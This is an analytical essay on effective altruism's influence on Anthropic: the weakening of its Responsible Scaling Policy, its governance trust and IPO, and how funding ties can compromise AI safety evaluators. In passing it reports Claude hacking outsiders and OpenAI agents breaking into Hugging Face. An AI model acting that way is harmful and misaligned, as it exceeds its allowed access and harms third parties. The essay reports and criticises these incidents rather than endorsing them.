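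Three of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. People with ties to the movement also sat on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps to choose its directors. In early 2025 the trust's three members were Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director at GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, who ran a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

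In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. According to Transformer, that was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The registrations show that Anthropic still looked for recruits among effective altruists, and that its competitors' employees were much less interested in going. But effective altruists could be a small minority at Anthropic, because thirty people would be well under 1% of the staff it had by November.

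The founders have nevertheless publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about it in 2025, she said she wasn't an expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Many effective altruists found this dishonest. Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, had co-founded two of the movement's best-known institutions and joined Anthropic that January. Forum users quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, where they had described themselves as excited about effective altruism. Others thought it was unfair to use someone's wedding page against them. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said the quotations in the press gave a misleading picture, because the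 company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company". But the employee also thought a journalist can make almost anyone look evasive by selecting the worst quotations.

The Amodeis may be telling the truth when they say they don't identify as effective altruists, since a person can sign a giving pledge without joining a movement. Even so, someone who knew Anthropic only from the Wired interview would have greatly underestimated its connection to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's conviction gave the founders an obvious reason to play down the connection. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, goes further and suggests that some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". This claim is hard to test because a denial would count as evidence of hiding.

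### Life inside the company

Ivan Vendrov started working at Anthropic in late 2022, when about forty people shared its office. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had made the pledge. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on his answer. Even if it didn't, the question would tend to put off applicants who wanted the money for themselves and attract those who shared the movement's attitude to giving.

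At lunch, a colleague remarked that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk. Another replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause they changed the subject. When the company brought in a sushi chef as a surprise, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

Vendrov had hoped to help decide how Anthropic could use AI for good, but found that it had already settled on products such as automated customer support, which would pay for bigger models and more research. He thought the leaders responded well to criticism. He also thought their reasoning was wrong somewhere, but he couldn't out-argue them, so he suppressed his doubts. Zoe Cremer described junior members of the movement in much the same position. Vendrov warns that he wrote from memory, held a junior post and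 mostly remembers the emotional moments.

Employees may sometimes have changed the company's policy. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Critics of Anthropic, relying on unnamed sources, say the company softened its opposition after staff objected but kept trying to weaken the bill. Staff have also been able to speak publicly about the danger of AI in general. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after Jacob Coxon resigned, key people still at Anthropic endorsed his warning, which hadn't happened after similar resignations elsewhere.

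### Giving up money for safety

Anthropic says it will sacrifice profit for safety. In October 2026, Dario Amodei defended its record in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both men's lists.

Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals, an explanation it later withdrew. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better, but regarded the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business.

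Amodei's list included support for SB 53, a later California law on AI safety, at a time when regulation was unpopular. Anthropic had also delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and put strict filters on its models to stop people using them to make biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

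The filters are the clearest case, because Karnofsky has described the work they involved. Different teams, each with other priorities, had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them running cheaply, persuade partner companies to use them and answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which made that protection a public goal.

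Published safety research is weaker evidence of the movement's influence. Anthropic has released studies in which its own models behave badly, and an ordinary software firm would be unlikely to advertise such results. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety research too, and customers who worry about AI may prefer a company that looks open about its faults.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

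The Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test, because Anthropic wrote down in advance what it would do. The first version, published in September 2023, set out "AI safety levels" based loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. As a model became capable of more harm, the company would need stronger safeguards before it could continue. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would stop until the safeguards caught up.

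Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting these rules "unilaterally", and that perhaps their most notable aspect was "our commitment to pause" training or delay release when the safeguards weren't ready. The document's description of the pause does not suggest that the commitment depended on competitors. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

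By then the company had already loosened some details. The first version required Anthropic to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Anthropic dropped this from later versions without listing the change. It also abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model that needed its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the range of employee theft those safeguards had to prevent.

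Anthropic changed its basic promise in February 2026. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally." Its commitments to delay now depend on its competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

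| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed those safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
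| Nobody has a clear lead, and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy, but it follows from the other three. It also describes the situation a close race is most likely to produce, so the company mostly limited its promise to stop to cases where stopping would harm it least.

Anthropic also added some obligations. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, an outside organisation must read the full version and publish its opinion. The individual reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. A rule about housemates is unusual, but in the Bay Area's safety community it excludes many qualified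 people.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change and says he is excited about it. He concedes that people could easily see the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

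He also says a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and hoped they would push companies to prepare safeguards and give governments something to turn into law. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead, though the company would have had to admit it was no longer acting safely.

Karnofsky thinks a company could spend years in a "grey zone" where it can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on its third level of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that if Anthropic had paused in the meantime, the public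 would probably have seen the pause as a false alarm while other companies took its place.

The next levels of safeguards were also out of reach. Anthropic would have had to protect its models from theft by the best-funded governments, and its leaders thought they might need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Anthropic would have to stop if the people judging the risk decided that a model had crossed a threshold, so everyone had a reason to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also lists this perverse incentive among the company's main justifications, along with the risk of falling behind less careful developers.

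The argument about unreachable goals is convincing, since people rarely work well towards a target they know they'll miss. The argument about pressure is weaker. A commitment to stop is supposed to require sacrifice, and Anthropic could have dealt with the temptation to misjudge the risk by letting an outsider judge it. Under the new policy, the chief executive and another senior employee still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

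### The critics' reply

Many critics cared less about the merits of the new policy than about what Anthropic's staff had told them about the old one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. When he asked them about an earlier supposed promise, not to push forward the state of AI, they replied that it was vague but that he should certainly hold Anthropic to the RSP. He didn't remember any of them saying that the RSP depended on other companies.

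Moskovitz and at least one other person reportedly left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would keep its best models private until a competitor had released something as good. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a strategy at the time but never an explicit commitment. People who heard that explanation and were then told to rely on the RSP instead had reason to feel misled in 2026.

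Another commenter said the revision broke a promise that people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. One example is a March 2024 statement by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that the company would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". Hubinger says critics have mischaracterised it.

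A third commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the revision without mentioning money. Amodei was about to become a billionaire, and Karnofsky would share in his wife's fortune. That is a good reason to check Karnofsky's arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so he at least wasn't breaking a promise of his own.

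Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wanted to credit him but asked where he had called it empty beforehand. Others had certainly doubted the policy early on, and someone who had argued against them now admitted that their view had held up better.

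I think Anthropic withdrew a promise when it updated its policy. It had the right to change the text, and Karnofsky doesn't believe it had yet released a high-risk model. If he's right, Anthropic never trained past a point where it was obliged to pause. But a commitment to stop is useful only if it still holds when stopping becomes hard, and Anthropic gave this one up because it expected stopping to become hard soon. Its employees had also presented the policy as firmer than it was.

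The defence also shows how effective altruists can reason about promises. Karnofsky wanted people to judge the changes on their merits, without presuming that a change is bad in itself. A consequentialist would naturally take that view. Most people think a promise adds a reason to act, so abandoning it requires more than a slightly better plan. Karnofsky does say that good policies should be hard to change for bad reasons, but he gives little weight to what a company owes the people who relied on the old policy.

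### The trust and the stock market

A company can also bind itself through the people who control it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who hold no shares in the company, formally appoint four of its seven directors, while the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore unite against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for more tests.

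The threat may matter even if nobody carries it out, because trustees who know that the founders can remove the whole body may avoid a confrontation. In *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, Tangermann (2026) cites an article in The Verge in which a former employee doubted that the trust "has any meaningful power". OpenAI's history supports this doubt, since its board had the authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't withstand pressure from employees and an investor.

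Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public, a record, and another $26 billion privately. By the end of the first day it was worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value soon fell towards $1 trillion. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though early employees have much more and recent ones much less. Someone with that much to lose may find it harder to support a delay that would lower the share price.

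Amodei addressed the worry on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. This sounds much like the promise that the company had withdrawn nine months earlier, but without any rule about who decides what is necessary. Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks".

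### The break with the safety movement

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems with little human help. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

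Adler may be describing his own circle, and Nolan gives no figures for safety researchers as a whole. The claim is less strange than it sounds, because a researcher who thinks every company is reckless will worry most about whichever one is ahead. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic also said it had at times struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a firm could build AI carefully and still succeed.

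Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, gives the most detailed criticism from inside. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he says he still believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world and that Anthropic selects for altruistic people. He thinks this is part of the problem, because employees who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and any safety rule that slows it down starts to look harmful.

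According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also believes Anthropic employees have an incentive to distrust OpenAI, because their own work is harder to justify if other companies are almost as responsible. He noticed how much this had affected his own judgement only after he left and had hundreds of conversations with outsiders.

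His account has limits, because he had already begun to doubt the company and people who resign have a reason to believe that those who stay are deceiving themselves. But he credits Anthropic with real sacrifices in 2026. A few months after declining to promise that it would slow down, the company brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

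The critics on LessWrong often belong to the same movements as the employees they criticise, and Karnofsky defended the revision on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone who blames effective altruism for Anthropic's conduct has to explain why so many of the company's fiercest critics are also effective altruists or rationalists.

### Community or competition

If OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done the same thing as Anthropic with far fewer ties to the movement, the movement probably isn't the main cause.

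| What Anthropic did | What the other two did | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a recruit to pledge shares to charity | Nothing similar is known | Community |
| Barred reviewers who live with or date its staff | Nothing similar is known | Community |
| Published the first policy of its kind in 2023 | Both followed with their own | Community at first, then imitation |
| Made safeguards depend on competitors in 2026 | Both had allowed for this in 2025 | Competition |
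| Used secret non-disparagement agreements | OpenAI did too | Ordinary corporate caution |
| Sold shares to the public | OpenAI filed for a listing but delayed it; DeepMind belongs to a listed company | The cost of computing power |

The fourth row is the most important. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its decision to adopt its own safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic reached the same position a year later. Its origins in effective altruism may have delayed the change, but they weren't necessary for it.

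Growth alone doesn't explain the revision either. A company that goes from forty people to more than 5,000 will hire many who have never heard of the movement, and they may care less about its promises. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been one of the most prominent effective altruists in the world.

Zarkesh combines the two explanations. He thinks Anthropic yields to competitive pressure and excuses this with altruism. That is plausible, but effective altruists aren't the only ones to use this excuse. OpenAI's founders also started a company because they didn't trust anyone else to control superintelligence. The movement may have made Anthropic's version of the excuse more sincere, and so harder for its employees to question.

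The companies' talks about slowing down together may test Zarkesh's explanation. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and indicate how fast its training is improving. Companies normally keep these figures secret, and Zarkesh calls their release an olive branch, though he suspects that a limit based on them might also suit OpenAI. If Anthropic accepts a workable limit that makes it lose its lead, that would be good evidence that its founders' beliefs still govern the company. If it finds a principled objection to every such limit, Zarkesh's explanation will look much stronger.

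## Who pays the organisations that check AI companies

Anthropic's revised safety policy sometimes requires outsiders to review its risk reports. OpenAI also called in outsiders after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days on site at OpenAI with two researchers from METR. Eight months earlier, Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

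An AI company that pays its own inspectors has a conflict of interest, and charitable funding is one alternative. However, one funder has provided more than half of the charitable money for AI safety, and the next large donors may own shares in the AI companies.

### One large funder

Coefficient's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* describes how the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and relies on Coefficient to find and assess grants. By one count in late 2025, Coefficient had given more than $205 million to AI safety since January 2024. That figure is probably too low, because Coefficient's technical research team alone reported about $40 million in grants for 2024 and over $140 million for 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a total of $336 million for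 alignment research.

In early 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that Good Ventures, through Coefficient, provided over half of all philanthropic spending on AI safety. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it. An organisation that lost this funding would have to dismiss most of its staff, so its director will pay close attention to Coefficient's views even if nobody there makes a demand.

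Coefficient acknowledged the problem in October 2025, when it wrote that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", as Transformer reports. It also estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Such an estimate is unusual for a funder to publish, since it implies that its main donor can't or won't support some of the best projects.

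By January 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can suffer, and rationalist organisations such as LessWrong and MIRI. Each decision may have been sensible, but AI safety organisations that lost this funding had no other funder of comparable size to ask.

Other funders include Jaan Tallinn, who has supported the field for years, and the Future of Life Institute, which received $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The Navigation Fund, which Jed McCaleb endowed with money he made from cryptocurrency, made over $60 million in grants across its causes in 2025. Longview Philanthropy advises other large donors. The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, some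 of it on protecting society from AI's dangers. Governments also contribute, for example to the UK's Alignment Project, though Berger says the American and British AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

Very few people decide where the charitable money goes. An estimate in early 2026 put the number who seriously assess AI safety grants at between 30 and 60 worldwide. Many researchers in the field share offices and houses, so some assessors will have to judge applications from friends.

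### From shareholders to inspectors

The funding loop that critics describe began with effective altruists, who made AI safety a priority when hardly anyone else would pay for it. Some then invested in AI companies or went to work for them, and their shares became enormously valuable. Many of these shareholders believe in giving money away and still think AI safety is important, so they may now fund the groups that check whether their companies are safe.

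Holden Karnofsky raised this problem when he defended Anthropic's new policy, writing that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become "a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. The policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic, but it's unclear how that applies to a charity funded by gifts from Anthropic's staff. Employees can give shares as well as cash, and the company matches those gifts with shares of its own. A charity that kept the shares would profit if their price rose. If it sold them at once, it would have no stake but might still hope for another gift the following year.

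The matching scheme is large enough to affect Anthropic's accounts. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company told prospective investors about a non-cash expense for its charitable giving. Other shareholders therefore bear part of the cost of employees' giving.

TNW points out that the loop also makes the budget for inspecting AI depend on AI share prices. If the shares fell by half, donors would have less to give, perhaps when companies short of money were cutting their own safety teams. A crash might also slow AI development, so the need for inspection wouldn't necessarily grow. Coefficient's older money is partly exposed too, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI models.

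Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the broader charge that money meant for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Coefficient's plans for 2026 don't fit that charge well. It expects to give away about $2 billion, half of it to GiveWell-recommended health charities, which mostly help poor people in Africa and Asia, though it called this increase in giving a one-off. The charge fits AI safety better, because grants for safety research mostly pay researchers' salaries, and many of the researchers belong to the movement or know people who do.

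### How much money might arrive

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer calculated that the pledge would be worth $37.8 billion, based on a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. By the stock market listing in November, its value had grown to $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

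| Value of Anthropic | Founders' pledge | Compared with Coefficient's $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion (February 2026) | About $38 billion | 5 times as much |
| $1.5 trillion (listing price, November 2026) | $112 billion | 14 times |
| $1 trillion (roughly where the shares fell soon afterwards) | About $75 billion | 9 times |

The company's value roughly quadrupled between the first two rows, while the pledge only tripled. Either the founders' share shrank as the company issued new stock, or the Forbes estimate was too high. The last row assumes that the pledge falls in proportion to the share price, so a few bad weeks on the stock market can lower its value by several times the amount Coefficient has given in its history.

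Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety, but even a small one could be a lot of money. If the founders spend $112 billion evenly over ten years and give 1% of it to technical safety research, that would be $112 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient's technical team gave in 2025. At 10%, it would be over $1.1 billion a year, about eight times what the team gave. Money could also come from Anthropic, which plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund, and from its employees, who will make their own decisions about giving.

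Much of this money will probably go elsewhere. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has been preparing for a surge by arranging a supply of $15 phones, since recipients need a phone to get the money. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell in July 2026 partly because it expected more donors. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes. One founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children.

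Most of the pledged money can't be donated yet, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Émile Torres warns that people's values change over time, but Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he trusts Anthropic's employees to honour most of their pledges. Charities still have good reason not to hire anyone on the strength of a pledge, because grants promised by FTX disappeared.

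The new donors could make funding either less concentrated or more so. Since 2025 Coefficient has run funds for particular causes that outsiders can join, aimed at people who give more than $250,000 a year. An engineer with a new $40 million fortune and little free time may be glad to let Coefficient's staff choose where to give. If hundreds do the same, the field will have hundreds of donors but still depend on one organisation's judgement. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies. He also said he had "basically no idea" how much it would grow, because Anthropic's donors will each make their own decisions.

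### What the organisations accept

Organisations that might receive these gifts have very different rules about them. In early 2026, Transformer asked several of them about their rules or looked up their policies.

| Organisation | Main work | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing how dangerous the most capable models are | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk |
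| Epoch AI | Tracking AI progress and building benchmarks | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees |
| FAR.AI | Safety research | No published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees |
| MIRI | Policy work and public warnings | No published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees |
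| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Journalism, including Transformer | Refuses money from the companies and from their employees |

METR's written rule would let it accept a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, though METR says it is stricter in practice and has turned donations down. A charity without a published policy may also refuse such gifts, but outsiders can't check whether it does. That matters less for MIRI, which has called for a halt to superintelligence development and so probably won't get many gifts from Anthropic's staff.

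Even a strict rule can miss money that arrives indirectly. If an employee gives to a fund at Coefficient, and the fund then makes a grant to an evaluator, the evaluator has taken nothing directly from the employee. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people claim a tax deduction now and choose a charity later, and grants from these can be anonymous. Anonymity helps somewhat, because an evaluator can't do favours for a donor it can't identify. But if half the field's donors work at one company, the evaluator will still know roughly where the money comes from.

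Epoch AI's late disclosure that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark shows how hidden funding can hurt an evaluator. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time the company announced its o3 model, in December 2024. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Readers who then learned about the funding wondered whether OpenAI had trained on the answers. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check whether it had.

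Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but it was only verbal, which is weak protection for a benchmark that investors and journalists treat as an independent test.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had exaggerated, because the two tests used different settings and somewhat different problems, and the released model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December. But the result was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch's decision to publish it is some evidence that Epoch could still be independent.

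### Does the money silence anyone?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The halt to frontier AI development that PauseAI US wants would be very bad for Anthropic's shareholders.

The refusal also has a more ordinary explanation. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so American law bars it from funding political campaigns and severely limits its support for lobbying. Coefficient has also said that it isn't good at funding politically charged advocacy. Good Ventures' funding cuts in 2024 and 2025 don't seem designed to help Anthropic either. It stopped funding MIRI, one of the company's fiercest critics, but it also stopped funding Republican think tanks and researchers who study digital minds, who are not among those critics. A donor worried about its reputation would be more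 likely to make these cuts than one trying to protect an investment.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna also moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. On the day of the listing Moskovitz told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Saying so that day strongly suggests he wasn't trying to shield Anthropic from criticism. But if the non-profit plans to spend the money on his favourite causes, those causes will still benefit when Anthropic does well.

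Organisations that take Coefficient's money have criticised Anthropic too. Greenblatt complained publicly when Anthropic narrowed its security requirements in May 2025, and Redwood received its $36.6 million six months later. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published both Elmore's accusation and a long article on the conflicts that Anthropic's money could create. METR has also questioned the methodology of a risk report, according to Mowshowitz's October 2026 review of Anthropic, but it is a less useful counter-example because it refuses the companies' money and so has less to lose. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI isn't a good counter-example either, because a funder that favoured Anthropic would have no reason to discourage criticism of its main competitor.

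These cases show that a grantee can criticise Anthropic and keep its funding, but not how many grantees have held back criticism. Greenblatt is one of the best-known researchers in the field, and a new organisation with enough money for six months may be more careful.

Funders can influence a field without silencing anyone, because they choose people who already agree with them. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would give to charities whose work suits their companies. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, which is what evaluators and alignment researchers provide. They can all say what they think while groups that want to stop AI remain small and poorly funded.

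The political donations of Anthropic's employees are evidence against a simple version of this prediction. By March 2026, employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who support AI safety regulation, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, a bill Anthropic at first opposed. But the company has since given $20 million to a group that backs such candidates, so employees who support them today aren't going against the company.

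### Williams's argument

Connor Williams makes the strongest claim about these ties in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), published on the day of Anthropic's listing. Williams argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should lead the opposition instead.

The argument is about both beliefs and ties of money and friendship. A second essay, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), concentrates on the beliefs. Williams writes that the view that humanity should let an all-powerful AI take control of its future is mainstream among effective altruists, and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei had just denied that he or Anthropic wants this, but Williams thinks the denial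 conflicts with Amodei's own writing and with statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Teslo's figure is one person's estimate, and answers would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Someone who thinks humanity might choose to trust a wise AI in 200 years and someone who would give up control in 2030 could both answer yes, though their views have little in common. The belief also doesn't depend on money. A philosopher with no shares may favour handing over control, while Moskovitz, who helped finance Anthropic, wants it to slow down.

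The claim about ties is easier to defend. People whose friends, former colleagues and donors work at AI companies have several reasons to prefer cooperation to a ban. The two organisations in these accounts that most clearly want to stop AI, PauseAI US and MIRI, also get no money from the field's largest funder, as Williams would expect. But many of Anthropic's critics come from the two movements, so the ties don't prevent members from opposing the industry, though they may reduce the number who do.

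Gifts from Anthropic's employees can't explain much of what charities have said so far, because most of the shares are still locked up. Only the hope of future gifts could have kept anyone quiet. A researcher could test whether gifts soften criticism by collecting what 50 safety organisations said about Anthropic in 2026, then recording which of them received money from its staff after spring 2027 and whether their criticism became milder than that of the others. The researcher would need to collect the statements first and keep track of organisations that closed, since those that criticised Anthropic most may be the ones that ran out of money.

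### How other industries pay their inspectors

The best evidence from outside AI is an experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Most auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was often higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

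Medicine has a milder version of the problem. A large 2017 review found that manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Few of these researchers can have been lying. A company can get a good result honestly by choosing what to compare its drug with, or by paying only for trials that are likely to succeed.

An employee's gift to a safety charity creates a weaker tie than a factory's fee to its auditor, because the employee doesn't hire the charity and can't dismiss it. The Gujarat reform also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying. But factories there also used to choose their auditors, as AI companies still do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided whom to invite, how long they could stay and what they could see. Even if METR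 refuses all industry money, it still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

A reform modelled on Gujarat would therefore have to deal with access as well as money. AI companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to the computing power they use, and a government body could assign evaluators from an approved list and guarantee them access to the models. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Berger would object that this is slow, since he thinks philanthropy can act while governments are still preparing, and Redwood and METR did reach OpenAI within weeks. Donors could copy part of the design without waiting for a law, by giving evaluators several years' funding in advance through a fund whose managers have no ties to any AI company. Such managers would be hard to find because the field has so few experienced grant-makers.
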